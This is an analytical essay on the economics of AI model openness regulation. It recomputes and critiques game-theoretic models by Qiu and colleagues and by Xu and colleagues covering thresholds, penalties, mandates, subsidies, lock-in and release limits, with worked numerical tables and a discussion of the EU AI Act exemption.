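Very weak models can have such a peak. If α0 is 0.05, *c* is 0.05, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the developer earns the most at an openness of about 0.5, where it makes 0.039, compared with 0.023 if it stays closed. A closed product this poor would sell badly, but the specialist can make it more than four times as good if the developer opens it halfway. A threshold of 0.4 has no effect because the developer already exceeds it. A penalty of little more than 0.001 is enough to make the developer meet a threshold of 0.6.

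For stronger models, the developer's profit usually falls steadily as openness rises, so it compares staying closed with opening to θ. It has three possible responses:

- **It opens to θ and no further**, if its profit at θ is positive and greater than its closed profit minus the penalty.
- **It absorbs the penalty**, if the closed model remains the more profitable choice after the developer has paid.
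- **It leaves the market**, if both choices lose money.

The penalty needed to open the model is the difference between its closed profit and its profit at θ:

p* = kα0 − {[εθ + k(1 − θ)]α1 − α0θ}

Here α1 is the performance the specialist would reach at an openness of θ.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, the conference version of the paper, that a curve defined by initial performance determines whether a regulator should raise the penalty or the threshold. The formula above shows why. If a developer is paying the penalty instead of complying, only a higher penalty can get it to open the model. If it is complying, a higher penalty has no effect, but a higher threshold makes it open the model further until compliance costs more than the penalty. At that point the developer closes the model completely instead of going back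 to the old threshold.

### A weak model: both firms can gain

Qiu and colleagues' main example uses α0 = 0.1, *c* = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. They assume Nash bargaining, in which the firms choose the δ that maximises the product of their two profits. The first two rows of the table give their results, and the other two apply the same formulas to cases that show why the rule works.

| Case | Openness | δ | α1 | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
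|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | About 0 | 0.53 | 0.102 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| θ = 0.6, p = 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.275 | 0.058 | 0.109 |
| The same rule, with δ kept at 0.53 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.327 | 0.023 | 0.162 |
| No rule, with δ set at 0.97 | About 0 | 0.97 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.003 |

Both firms gain from the rule, and the developer never pays the penalty. Performance rises from 0.102 to 0.275, so there is much more revenue to divide.

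The last row of the table shows why the firms need a rule to reach an outcome they both prefer. The developer will open the model willingly only if it gets almost all of the remaining licence revenue. But the firms agree on δ before the release decision, and a developer that had already secured 97% would earn 0.092 by keeping the model closed and only 0.058 by opening it. It would keep the model closed and leave the specialist with 0.003, so the specialist would never agree to that share. With a penalty of 0.05, staying closed earns the developer only 0.042, so the specialist can offer 97% and trust the developer to open the model.

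The third row shows how much the developer's gain depends on this new bargain. If δ stayed at 0.53, the developer would still open the model but would earn less than half of what it earned without the rule. A firm with long contracts or published prices might be stuck at the old δ for some time.

A small change to the rule can also remove the benefit. If the regulator raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 and left the penalty at 0.05, the developer would keep the model closed and pay the penalty, because opening it would cost more. Each firm would then earn 0.023, less than half its profit without any rule. A penalty of 0.1 would lead the developer to open the model to 0.8. The specialist would then earn 0.19, but the developer would earn only 0.029.

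### A strong model: the specialist gains and the total shrinks

The result is different for a model with an α0 of 1, a *c* of 0.01 and an ε of 0.1. Qiu and colleagues plot this case and find a region where a higher threshold transfers profit from the developer to the specialist. The figures below are new calculations from their formulas, with δ kept at 0.5 to make the effects easier to see.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit | Total |
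|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays closed | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| θ = 0.3, p = 0.35 | Stays closed and pays | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| θ = 0.3, p = 0.40 | Opens to 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| θ = 0.6, p = 0.40 | Stays closed and pays | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| θ = 0.6, p = 0.50 | Leaves the market | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the developer opens the model only if the penalty exceeds about 0.38 of what the model would earn while closed. If the model would earn $100 million a year, the penalty would have to exceed $38 million. A smaller penalty does not make the model any more open. If it is a fine, the government at least collects the money, but money spent on paperwork raises no revenue.

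Opening the model raises its performance from 1 to 1.097, but the two firms together earn 0.20 less. The developer spends 0.30 on release and the specialist spends 0.03 on improvement. In return, they gain 0.10 in extra revenue and 0.03 in reputation. The weak model had much more room for improvement and cost much less to release.

No penalty can make the developer comply with a threshold above about 0.385, because it would lose money by complying. At a threshold of 0.6, it would lose 0.28. If the penalty is below 0.49, the developer stays closed and pays it. A higher penalty makes the developer leave the market, and the specialist then loses the model too.

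These results also change if the firms can renegotiate. Suppose the regulator sets an unattainable threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.2. Under Nash bargaining, δ rises to about 0.6 and each firm's profit falls by 0.1, so the specialist pays half of a penalty imposed on the developer. This sharing lets the developer stay in business until the penalty approaches 0.99, rather than 0.49.

Renegotiation also affects who gains from a threshold that the developer can meet. At a threshold of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.4, δ rises to about 0.57. Any higher share would tempt the developer to stay closed, so the firms agree on that share, and the specialist earns 0.62 and the developer 0.16. A penalty of 0.6 removes the temptation, and the firms settle on a δ of about 0.87. The developer then earns 0.37 and the specialist 0.40, both less than the roughly 0.49 each earned without the rule. A penalty slightly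 larger than necessary can therefore help the specialist more than a very large one.

### Corrections to the published algebra

The figures above come directly from the profit formulas because several of the derived results in the July 2025 version of the paper are wrong. These errors matter to anyone using the game to set a penalty.

Proposition 3 of that version gives the penalty that separates closed from open release as θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1. The derivation uses the same α1 for both choices, but a closed model earns revenue on roughly α0 and an open one on the higher performance that the specialist reaches. In the weak-model case with δ at 0.97, the formula gives 0.195 if α1 is the open model's performance and 0.109 if it is the closed model's. Both values exceed the 0.05 penalty at which the developer complies in the paper's own example. The correct figure is about 0.034.

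The error is smaller for the strong model, to which the specialist adds relatively little. At a threshold of 0.3, the formula gives between 0.42 and 0.43, but the correct figure is 0.38. A regulator who relied on the formula would set the penalty too high, especially for weak models.

Qiu and colleagues state that the specialist abandons the model if ω is greater than (1 − δ)/(c − δ). They use the same expression to mark where the developer withdraws and to set an upper limit on useful thresholds. But the condition can bind only if *c* is greater than 1, which would mean that running the model costs more than all the revenue it brings in. In the weak-model case, the expression is negative, so it can't be an upper limit. The limit that matters is the developer's break-even point, which is 0.385 in the strong-model case.

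The derivation of the developer's intermediate choices also has a sign error, with −(δ + c) in place of δ − c. The equation given earlier has the correct sign. That equation has no solution between 0 and 1 in either worked example, so the error doesn't affect the main result that weak models respond to smaller penalties than strong ones.

### The cost of release and the number of specialists

Much of the pessimism about strong models comes from one term, the release cost α0ω. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers, the paper assumes how the costs and benefits of openness grow without validating those assumptions, and its framework offers no policy lessons yet.

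The objection is serious for the cost of release. A developer spends almost nothing to upload weights or rewrite a licence. Careful documentation and safety testing cost more, but it isn't clear that they cost 30% of a strong model's revenue, as the formula implies at an openness of 0.3. If release cost nothing, a penalty of 0.08, rather than 0.38, would be enough to make the developer open the strong model to 0.3. The firms' total profit would rise from 0.99 to 1.09 instead of falling. The developer would also still make money at an openness of 0.6, so a penalty of about 0.17 would make it open the model that far, and nobody would leave the market.

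The number of specialists also matters, because the game has only one, while a developer releases a model once however many firms adapt it. Suppose ten specialists work in separate fields, each like the strong-model case, and the developer pays the cost of release only once. Opening to 0.3 then costs the developer 1.11, or 11% of its closed revenue of 10, compared with 38% when there was one specialist. Total profit rises from 9.9 to about 10.6. The prediction that openness rules reduce total profit for strong models therefore depends on assumptions that may not hold for a widely used model.

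Even with these changes, it takes a larger penalty to get the developer of a strong model to open it, because a developer with a good closed product has more revenue to lose. Without the cost of release, the developer of a weak model with an α0 of 0.1 and otherwise the same parameters as the strong one would open it to 0.3 with no penalty, while the developer of the strong model would still need a penalty of 0.08.

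### What the game leaves out

A developer can charge high fees for a strong closed model only if customers have no good alternative. If competition cut δ from 0.5 to 0.2 in the version with no cost of release, the penalty needed to make the developer open the strong model to 0.3 would fall from 0.08 to 0.006. A threshold might therefore work much better in a crowded market. But rivals can also make openness less attractive to the developer, because specialists may find it easier to switch to a competitor. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), by Fasheng Xu and three co-authors, includes a new competitor of this kind and lets the first developer change its price.

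The developer already has its model when the game begins, so the rule can't discourage it from training one. But the strong developer's profit falls from 0.49 to 0.11 when it opens to 0.3. If the model had cost 0.3 to train, a developer that expected the rule would not have trained it, and the specialist would earn nothing instead of 0.68. A complete account would combine this game with the basic one, in which the developer chooses α0.

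Qiu and colleagues treat the gain in reputation as a constant share of revenue, but Jamison and Yu's estimates suggest that most of the benefit comes later, through better future models. Jamison and Yu also assume that owners decide how open a model will be well before its release, because training and safety work take months. If they are right, a new threshold would mostly affect the next generation of models, whereas developers in Qiu and colleagues' game respond at once.

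The total in the tables covers only the two firms, not the people who use the product. In the strong-model case, performance rises by 0.097 while the firms together lose 0.20. To offset that loss, users would need to gain about two units of benefit, beyond what they pay, from each unit of extra performance. That is possible for a medical tool but less likely for a slightly better chatbot.

The game also leaves out anyone harmed by misuse. It measures success by openness, performance and profit, so a model that helps criminals counts the same as one that helps hospitals. Qiu and colleagues accept that a regulator would have to weigh the safety risks of stronger models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models safety rules in a separate game with a regulator, a developer and specialists.

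Qiu and colleagues note that some companies might aim for a threshold even if the penalty is trivial, either because it gives them a target or because they expect competitors to meet it. Either motive would make a rule more effective than the game predicts. Firms may also bargain in ways that no standard formula describes.

In the game, one number for openness determines the specialist's costs, the developer's fees, who pays for hosting, and the developer's reputation. In practice, a developer can change these separately. Publishing the weights makes adaptation much cheaper. Removing a licence's limit on commercial use mostly affects the developer's fees, and publishing training data does little for most specialists, though it matters to researchers. If a regulator required the developer to publish training data, the developer would bear a real cost and adaptation might hardly increase, but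 the formula would show the specialist investing more.

Two more detailed accounts of openness support this criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) separates what a developer publishes, what it permits others to do, and how it organises development and maintenance. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026, *Wisconsin Law Review*) argue that the law should address the openness of each component. A regulator who wanted more adaptation could then require developers to release the components that specialists use most and let them decide whether to release the rest.

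### The European exemption as an incentive

The European AI Act's exemption for models without systemic risk is the closest match to the rule in the game. The Commission's conditions for an open release correspond to θ, and the cost of the paperwork that exempt developers avoid corresponds to *p*.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives a rough idea of the size of *p*. It estimated that complying with the strictest rules then under discussion would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to present the cost as small. But the estimate also covers duties that the open-source exemption doesn't remove, so the exemption is probably worth less than these figures suggest.

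Suppose a developer invests $100 million in a strong model that earns $200 million while closed. At 1.34% of the investment, the exemption would save it $1.34 million. With the parameters used above, opening the model to an openness level of 0.3 would cost it $76 million, or $16 million if releasing a model were free. The game's numbers are only illustrative, but the saving is less than a tenth of even the $16 million. The exemption would persuade almost no company to give up a successful closed model, and the developer would treat the paperwork as an ordinary business expense.

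The exemption can influence a developer that already wants to publish. The developer of the very weak model described earlier opens it halfway without any rule, and a penalty of about 0.5% of the adapted model's revenue leads the developer to meet a threshold of 0.6. In practice, a company might publish weights under a licence that narrowly fails the European conditions. If the restriction responsible earns the company little, the company might remove it to avoid the paperwork.

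The exemption may have a purpose other than encouraging openness, so a small incentive isn't necessarily a failure. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Tech Brew (2024) that the duties it lifts are obligations to be transparent. On this view, the exemption spares open developers from providing information that outsiders can already get.

Above 10^25 FLOP, the exemption lapses and the duties for systemic risk begin. In the game, these duties cost the developer the same amount at every level of openness. If they cost 0.05, the strong developer's closed profit falls from 0.49 to 0.44, and its profit at an openness of 0.3 falls from 0.11 to 0.06. The difference is still 0.38, so the duties give the developer no reason to open the model. Bommasani warns that seemingly neutral rules often cost more for open releases. If these duties did, they would give the developer a reason to keep the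 model closed.

Qiu and colleagues recommend the opposite, with penalties that rise with a model's performance so that developers of strong models can't simply pay and stay closed. The European incentive disappears for the strongest models, which would need the largest one. That would be a mistake if more openness were the only aim, but the Act ends the exemption because of risks to the public, which the game omits. A regulator who worries about those risks may not want to push developers to release the strongest models openly.

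For an open developer near the limit, how much compute it uses probably matters more than which licence it chooses. Training with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP would normally let it keep the exemption and avoid the systemic-risk duties, which are likely to cost much more than the documents.

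## How developers adjust prices and openness under a mandate or subsidy

Qiu and colleagues' game has no rival developer for the specialist to switch to. In the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Fasheng Xu, Xiaoyu Wang, Wei Chen and Karen Xie add a rival and analyse how a developer that expects it changes both its prices and its openness in response to a rule.

### Two periods and a rival

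In the first period, a single developer supplies the model. It sets a fee *w* per unit of use and an openness level η, and the specialist then decides how much to adapt the model. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model, and the specialist stays or switches.

The specialist's adaptation, *Q*, also equals the quality of the finished product and the amount people use it. The specialist earns *R* − *w* on each unit of use, where *R* is its revenue per unit. (The paper writes θ for *R*, but here θ is the openness threshold.) The openness level η measures only how much easier the developer has made adaptation, unlike the ω of the previous game. It runs from 0 to 1.5 in the paper's main example. The paper's *c* scales the cost of adaptation and is not the hosting cost. It equals 1 in the example, so the formulas below leave it out.

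| Period and model | Specialist's cost of adaptation |
|---|---|
| First period, developer's model | Q₁² / (1 + η₁) |
| Second period, staying with the developer | Q₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)] |
| Second period, switching to the rival | Q₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)] |

The term *kQ₁* stands for experience. A firm that has run a model for a while knows how it fails and which instructions work, and *k* measures how much this knowledge lowers the cost of further adaptation. The knowledge helps only if the firm stays with the same family of models.

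In the last row, η₁ is the public spillover, or how much the developer's earlier publications help a firm adapting the rival's model. For example, DeepSeek built one version of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the same free fine-tuning software supports both. A firm that had adapted the Qwen model could reuse part of its setup for DeepSeek's.

### When the specialist stays

The specialist adapts the model until another unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(R − w₁)/2. Its profit in either period is D(R − w)²/4, where D is the expression that divides Q² in the table.

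In the second period, both suppliers choose the greatest possible openness because there is no later competitor to worry about. The rival charges the low fee, and the developer has to match it to have any chance of keeping the specialist. With these terms equal, the specialist only has to compare 1 + kQ₁ with 1 + η₁. It stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

so its experience must be worth at least as much as the public spillover. Substituting for Q₁ gives the most openness the developer can offer without losing the specialist:

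η₁ = k(R − w₁) / [2 − k(R − w₁)]

More openness increases use and therefore experience, but it increases the spillover faster. A lower fee increases experience without adding to the spillover. If *R* is 5 and *k* is 0.20, the developer can keep the specialist at an openness of up to 0.33 with a fee of 2.5, or up to 0.82 with a fee of 0.5. Xu and colleagues call this learning-based lock-in, because the specialist can leave without a charge but would lose the value of what it has learned.

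### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

As long as the specialist's later choice stays the same, a more open model gets more use and earns the developer more income. The developer therefore opens its model either fully or exactly to the limit, which leaves three strategies.

| Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | Full | The specialist switches to the rival |
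| Defend | High | Up to the limit for the high fee | The specialist stays |
| Dominate | Low | Up to the limit for the low fee | The specialist stays |

The next table works through the paper's example, with *R* at 5, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Learning strength *k* | Harvest profit | Defend profit | Dominate profit | Openness chosen | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
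| 0.15 | **7.81** | 7.31 | 5.94 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 | 5.1 | 12.9 |

The developer changes from Harvest to Defend when *k* reaches about 0.192, and from Defend to Dominate at about 0.237. Openness drops sharply and then recovers as learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, the developer would have to give up too much current income to keep the specialist, so it publishes everything, charges the high fee and loses the specialist. When learning is moderate, it can keep the specialist by holding information back. When learning is strong, a low fee is profitable because the extra use gives the specialist a reason to stay.

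### What a full-openness mandate does

If a regulator requires an openness of 1.5, the developer can no longer keep the specialist. A low fee then has no future benefit, so the developer charges 2.5. The result is Harvest at every learning strength in the example.

At a *k* of 0.15, the mandate changes nothing. At 0.20, the developer was withholding information and already charging the high fee, so the mandate raises adaptation in both periods. The developer's profit falls by only 0.10.

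When *k* is 0.25, the mandate replaces a low fee with a high one. First-period adaptation falls from about 5.1 to 3.1, even though the model is more open, and second-period adaptation rises from about 12.9 to 14.1. Xu and colleagues define welfare as the profits of both developers and the specialist plus the benefit to users, which is Q²/2 in each period. The next table applies this definition at *k* = 0.25 and *k* = 0.26.

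| | No rule, *k* = 0.25 | No rule, *k* = 0.26 | Mandate, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period adaptation | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Second-period adaptation | 12.9 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Developer's profit | 9.0 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Specialist's profit | 40.5 | 42.7 | 35.5 |
| Users' benefit | 95.9 | 106.6 | 103.8 |
| Welfare | 145.4 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

At 0.25 the mandate raises welfare by about 6%. The gains go to the rival and to users, while the specialist loses about 12% of its profit.

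### The openness trap

At 0.26 the same mandate lowers welfare by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, in which the higher fee lowers welfare in the first period by more than easier switching raises it in the second. The trap arises only if the developer would otherwise choose Dominate and learning is strong enough for the first-period loss to exceed the second-period gain.

In the example, this happens when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, roughly the top third of the range in which the developer chooses Dominate. It happens there because the developer is already almost fully open. At *k* = 0.26, its openness is 1.41 out of 1.5, so the mandate adds little openness while the fee rises fivefold. Just above 0.267, the developer could open fully, charge the low fee and still keep the specialist, so the mandate would change nothing.

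The trap depends on the developer being free to raise its fee. If the fee stayed at 0.5, full openness would raise first-period adaptation from 5.1 to 5.6. Xu and colleagues' main example is Alibaba, which sells access to its open Qwen models through its own cloud. They leave out self-hosting and competing hosts, which could undercut a high fee if the licence allowed it. The trap is therefore more plausible for a hosted model whose developer must publish tools and documentation, or for open weights whose licence restricts other hosts.

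No law described so far requires full openness. The documents waived by the European exemption would otherwise go to regulators and business customers, so they would help a rival much less than public files would. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction but do not claim that confidential disclosure would avoid the trap.

### When experience carries over

Some of what a specialist learns from adapting one model must help with any model, just as its data and tests do. In an extension, Xu and colleagues assume that experience with the developer's model also lowers the cost of adapting the rival's, with a separate parameter, k̂, for the strength of this effect. Keeping the specialist is then harder, and the developer must be less open to do it.

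When k̂ is 0.05 in the same example, the developer no longer chooses Dominate at any learning strength in the range, and a mandate raises welfare wherever it has any effect. At a *k* of 0.25, the mandate raises welfare from about 60 to 194.

A little transfer is enough to remove the trap. In the example, the trap persists only if k̂ is below about 0.0048, roughly a fiftieth of the *k* at which the trap occurs, and the public spillover is at least two-thirds as strong as the main example assumes.

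The trap is just as sensitive to the specialist's other costs. In a version with a high fee of 2.25 and a *k* of 0.26, a mandate lowers welfare if the specialist has no other costs, but raises it if each unit of use also costs the specialist 0.25 in computing or data, or 5% of its revenue.

When the rival has to pay to enter the market, the effect of a mandate depends on the entry cost. If the cost is low, the trap becomes somewhat larger, because society has to bear the entry cost of the rival that the mandate brings in. If the cost is between about 2.8 and 7.0 in the example, the developer would, without a mandate, limit openness enough to make entry unprofitable and then charge the high fee in the second period. A mandate ends that exclusion and raises welfare even after subtracting the entry cost.

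Two simplifications could matter as much as these. The developer can choose only between two fees, so it cannot raise its fee moderately. The specialist chooses its adaptation for the current period alone, ignoring the later value of the experience it gains. Xu and colleagues leave both for future work.

### Subsidies that raise the price

A government could instead subsidize each unit of use, so that the specialist pays less while the developer still receives its full fee. Xu and colleagues study this policy, using a low fee of 0.8 and a subsidy of 0.5 in their example. The table applies their formulas at two learning strengths where the subsidy changes the developer's strategy.

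| | *k* = 0.06, no subsidy | *k* = 0.06, subsidy | *k* = 0.185, no subsidy | *k* = 0.185, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Defend | Harvest | Dominate | Defend |
| Specialist's first-period payment per unit | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| First-period openness | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| First-period adaptation | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Second-period adaptation | 5.7 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
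| Developer's profit | 7.9 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Specialist's profit | 13.6 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Cost to the government | – | 9.2 | – | 5.1 |

In the first case everyone gains, including the developer, and the gains far exceed the cost to the government. In the second, the government spends 5.1, and the specialist pays more per unit for a less open model. The subsidy increases use under every strategy, but the developer earns more from each extra unit at the high fee, so it switches from the low fee to the high one.

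Both cases occur only in narrow ranges of *k*, from 0.050 to 0.066 for the good one and from 0.180 to 0.187 for the bad one. Outside these ranges, the developer keeps its strategy and the subsidy only raises adaptation. Real programmes also differ from this subsidy. The European Union's AI Factories, for example, give firms access to supercomputers and do not refund their model bills.

A government could require a subsidized developer to cap its fee, but the developer could still reduce openness. If the government required only openness, the developer could raise the fee. Xu and colleagues suggest examining conditions on both, but they have not tested whether this would work.

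### When the developer buys the specialist

If the developer and the specialist merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged company also has no reason to withhold openness from its own product team, so it chooses full openness. In the main example, this raises first-period adaptation to 6.25, more than under any strategy above.

The drawback of a merger is that the product team may have to use the company's own model. At a *k* of 0.15, an independent specialist would switch to the rival and reach an adaptation of 14.1 in the second period, while the merged company reaches only 12.1. The merger raises the two firms' joint profit from 43.4 to 45.9, but welfare falls from 154 to 139. Joint profit rises whenever *k* exceeds about 0.124, while welfare rises only above about 0.176, so between those values the firms would want a merger that lowers welfare.

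Xu and colleagues also consider a merged company that can use the rival's model for part of its work. The company does so when it is more profitable, and this raises welfare compared with a complete tie. If learning is strong enough, the company moves all its work back to its own model. Welfare can then fall because the company ignores the losses to users and the rival.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor's parent company fits this part of the analysis better than any example in the paper. The purchase's effect would depend on how much of Cursor's work stays open to outside models. OpenAI also has a say in this, since it planned to withdraw its models after the purchase, whereas in the paper the rival is always willing to sell.

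### Which results survive both models

| | Qiu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | One developer | A rival arrives in the second period |
| Rule | A threshold, with a penalty the developer can choose to pay | Compulsory full openness |
| Price | A revenue share that the firms bargain over | A high or low fee that the developer sets |
| Quality of the base model | Varies and drives the result | The same for both developers |
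| Why openness hurts the developer | Lost fees and the cost of release | Lost future business |
| Specialist's experience | No effect | Lowers its later costs |

In both models, greater openness leads the specialist to adapt more at a given price, but the developer then raises its price and takes back part of the benefit. The developer's revenue share nearly doubles in Qiu and colleagues' weak-model example, and its first-period fee can rise fivefold in Xu and colleagues' example. The two models share this result despite quite different assumptions, so the safest lesson to take from them is that a regulator judging an openness rule also needs to consider how the developer's price will respond.

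The two papers differ on whether a rule can help the developer. In Qiu and colleagues' weak-model example, it does, through the new bargain. In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer could have chosen full openness without a rule, so a mandate cannot raise its profit. Qiu and colleagues' results on strong and weak AI models also don't carry over to Xu and colleagues' analysis, which assumes that both developers' AI models are equally good.

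The two approaches can be combined by letting the developer in Xu and colleagues' model pay a penalty instead of complying. At a *k* of 0.25, full openness costs the developer 1.19, or about 13% of its income, so it would pay any smaller penalty and keep its low fee. At a *k* of 0.20, a penalty slightly above 0.10 would make it comply.

A partial threshold can also lead the developer to open fully. At a *k* of 0.20, a threshold of 0.5 is too high for the developer to keep the specialist while charging the high fee. It could keep the specialist by charging the low fee, but it earns more by giving up the specialist and opening fully.

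### Whether anyone has measured learning

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to measure *k*. Researchers would randomly assign similar teams different amounts of experience with one model, then give them new adaptation tasks with the same quality target. If teams with four units of experience needed half as much money as beginners, *k* would be 0.25. Repeating the tasks on a rival's model would measure k̂. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so it is unknown whether real specialists fall in the range where a mandate helps or the range where it harms.

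Computing bills would be a poor substitute, because much of the cost is engineers' time. Xu and colleagues cite a project that fine-tuned a small Llama model to choose headlines. The two hours of training cost about $3, but the researchers rated the effort of putting it into practice as high.

*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measures part of the cost of switching, using a conversation history moved from a DeepSeek model to a Qwen model. DeepSeek had stored the history and charged a reduced price for it. Moving a 10,000-token history cost about 13 times as much as staying, and moving a 200,000-token history cost about 26 times as much. But Qwen charged 44% to 47% less than DeepSeek did for a history it had not stored, so the extra cost of switching came from losing the discount on stored text, not from anything the customer had learned.

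Evidence on how well instructions transfer between models is mixed. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts using one model and ran them on others. Prompts shortened with one of Google's Gemma models scored 96.7% on average across five other models, and those from a Mistral model scored 88.8%, though prompts from some other models transferred less well. Knowledge of how to instruct one model is therefore fairly portable to others, at least for the short tasks in the study.

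Trained add-ons are less portable. *Don't Start Over* (2026) deals with soft prompts, strings of numbers that a firm trains to personalise a model's answers for each user. They don't work with a new model, but the researchers propose a small converter so that the firm doesn't have to retrain them all. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a team that had to replace the model in a working product. The team tried three ways of rewriting its instructions, but could judge every candidate by the same quality measures. It expected the replacement to be at least as good as the old system and cheaper to run.

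Market data show that customers often stay with a developer, but not why. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied three months of use on OpenRouter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 versus $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% versus 72.9%). Users of the previous Sonnet also moved to the new one, as learning-based lock-in would predict, but Fradkin notes that a strong brand or qualities that benchmarks miss could explain the same pattern.

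Customers don't seem to have been strongly locked in to closed models. In mid-2025 these models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, though they cost several times as much as open ones, according to a study cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. But the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and Chinese open-weight models later accounted for most enterprise use on OpenRouter.

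The effect of fees is also uncertain. In Xu and colleagues' example, the low fee produces 80% more adaptation than the high one at the same openness. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that overall use responds only weakly to price. If that were true of a single developer's customers, a low fee would do little to attract or keep them, and raising it after a mandate would drive few away. But the study compares different models at different prices, and expensive models are often better, so differences in quality may hide the effect of price. Fradkin points out that to measure that effect, researchers would have to observe what happens when one model's price changes.

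Fradkin also found that the four popular apps in his study each used several models at once, including Claude and DeepSeek in the two coding apps. A firm that works this way has experience with the rival's model before it considers switching, whereas Xu and colleagues' specialist uses one model at a time.

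## How limits on releasing the most capable models change what is released

The rules in both economic models push developers towards openness, but a release limit pushes them away from it by making publishing the more expensive choice. One change to Qiu and colleagues' game shows how a developer might respond.

### When publishing carries the cost

In Qiu and colleagues' game, a developer pays a penalty *p* if its openness ω falls short of a threshold. Suppose instead that it incurs a cost *q* if its openness reaches a limit, and the rest of the game stays the same. The cost might be an outside audit, a licence application or the risk of a lawsuit. Qiu and colleagues did not study this case, and the figures below are new calculations from their formulas.

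A limit makes no difference to a developer that would stay closed anyway, so this example uses one that wants to publish. The baseline performance α0 is 0.1, the hosting cost *c* is 0.05 and the developer's revenue share δ is 0.5. The developer's gain from an open release, ε, is 0.5 instead of the 0.1 used earlier. Qiu and colleagues treat ε as reputation, but it can also stand for income from a related service, such as the cloud computing that Alibaba sells to people who use its free models. The developer's profit then rises with openness, so without a limit it publishes everything.

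Now suppose the limit covers any openness of 0.6 or more.

| Cost of crossing the limit | What the developer does | α1 | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Opens fully | 0.575 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | Opens fully and pays | 0.575 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 or more | Stops just short of 0.6 | 0.331 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The developer switches from full release to a release just under the limit when *q* exceeds about 0.09, the difference in its profit between the two. Below that point, the rule doesn't affect the specialist. Above it, the specialist loses almost half its profit, even though the rule has no provisions about specialists. Raising *q* further has no effect, so refusing a licence outright leads to the same release as a charge of 0.10.

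A stricter limit needs a higher cost for exceeding it, *q*, because the developer gives up more by staying under it. If the limit starts at an openness of 0.3, *q* has to exceed about 0.13, while 0.03 is enough if it starts at 0.9.

The game leaves out people harmed by misuse of the model. Suppose that publishing above the limit causes them an expected loss *h*, and that publishing below it causes none. Without a rule, the developer publishes however large *h* is. The textbook remedy is to charge the developer the full harm, so that *q* equals *h*, but in this example that leads to too little openness when *h* is between 0.09 and 0.24. The developer stops short of 0.6 once *q* exceeds 0.09, because it ignores what the specialist loses. The two firms together lose 0.24 when it does so, so the limit is worth having only if *h* is above 0.24, or higher still if users also gain from the better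 product.

### A weaker model, partial access or a delay

In practice, release limits apply to models above some size, compute or ability, so a developer can publish a smaller model freely and keep the large one behind an API, perhaps with a fine-tuning service. The next table compares these options. It omits the cost of release, which in the game grows with model quality and would make publishing weak models look artificially attractive. "Partial access" means an openness just under 0.6, and the other parameters are unchanged.

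| Field | What the developer releases | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation adds most of the value (α0 = 0.1) | The whole model, fully open | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| | The whole model, with partial access | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| | A model half as good, fully open | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| The base model is already strong (α0 = 1) | The whole model, fully open | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| | The whole model, with partial access | 0.59 | 0.86 |
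| | A model half as good, fully open | 0.49 | 0.70 |

When adaptation adds most of the value, the developer and the firm adapting its model both do better with a weak open model than with restricted access to a strong one, but they prefer the restricted model when the base model is already strong. A developer that serves many fields can offer both. OpenAI did this with no release limit in place when it published gpt-oss and kept GPT-5 closed, so a small open model offered alongside a large closed one is poor evidence that a limit has had an effect.

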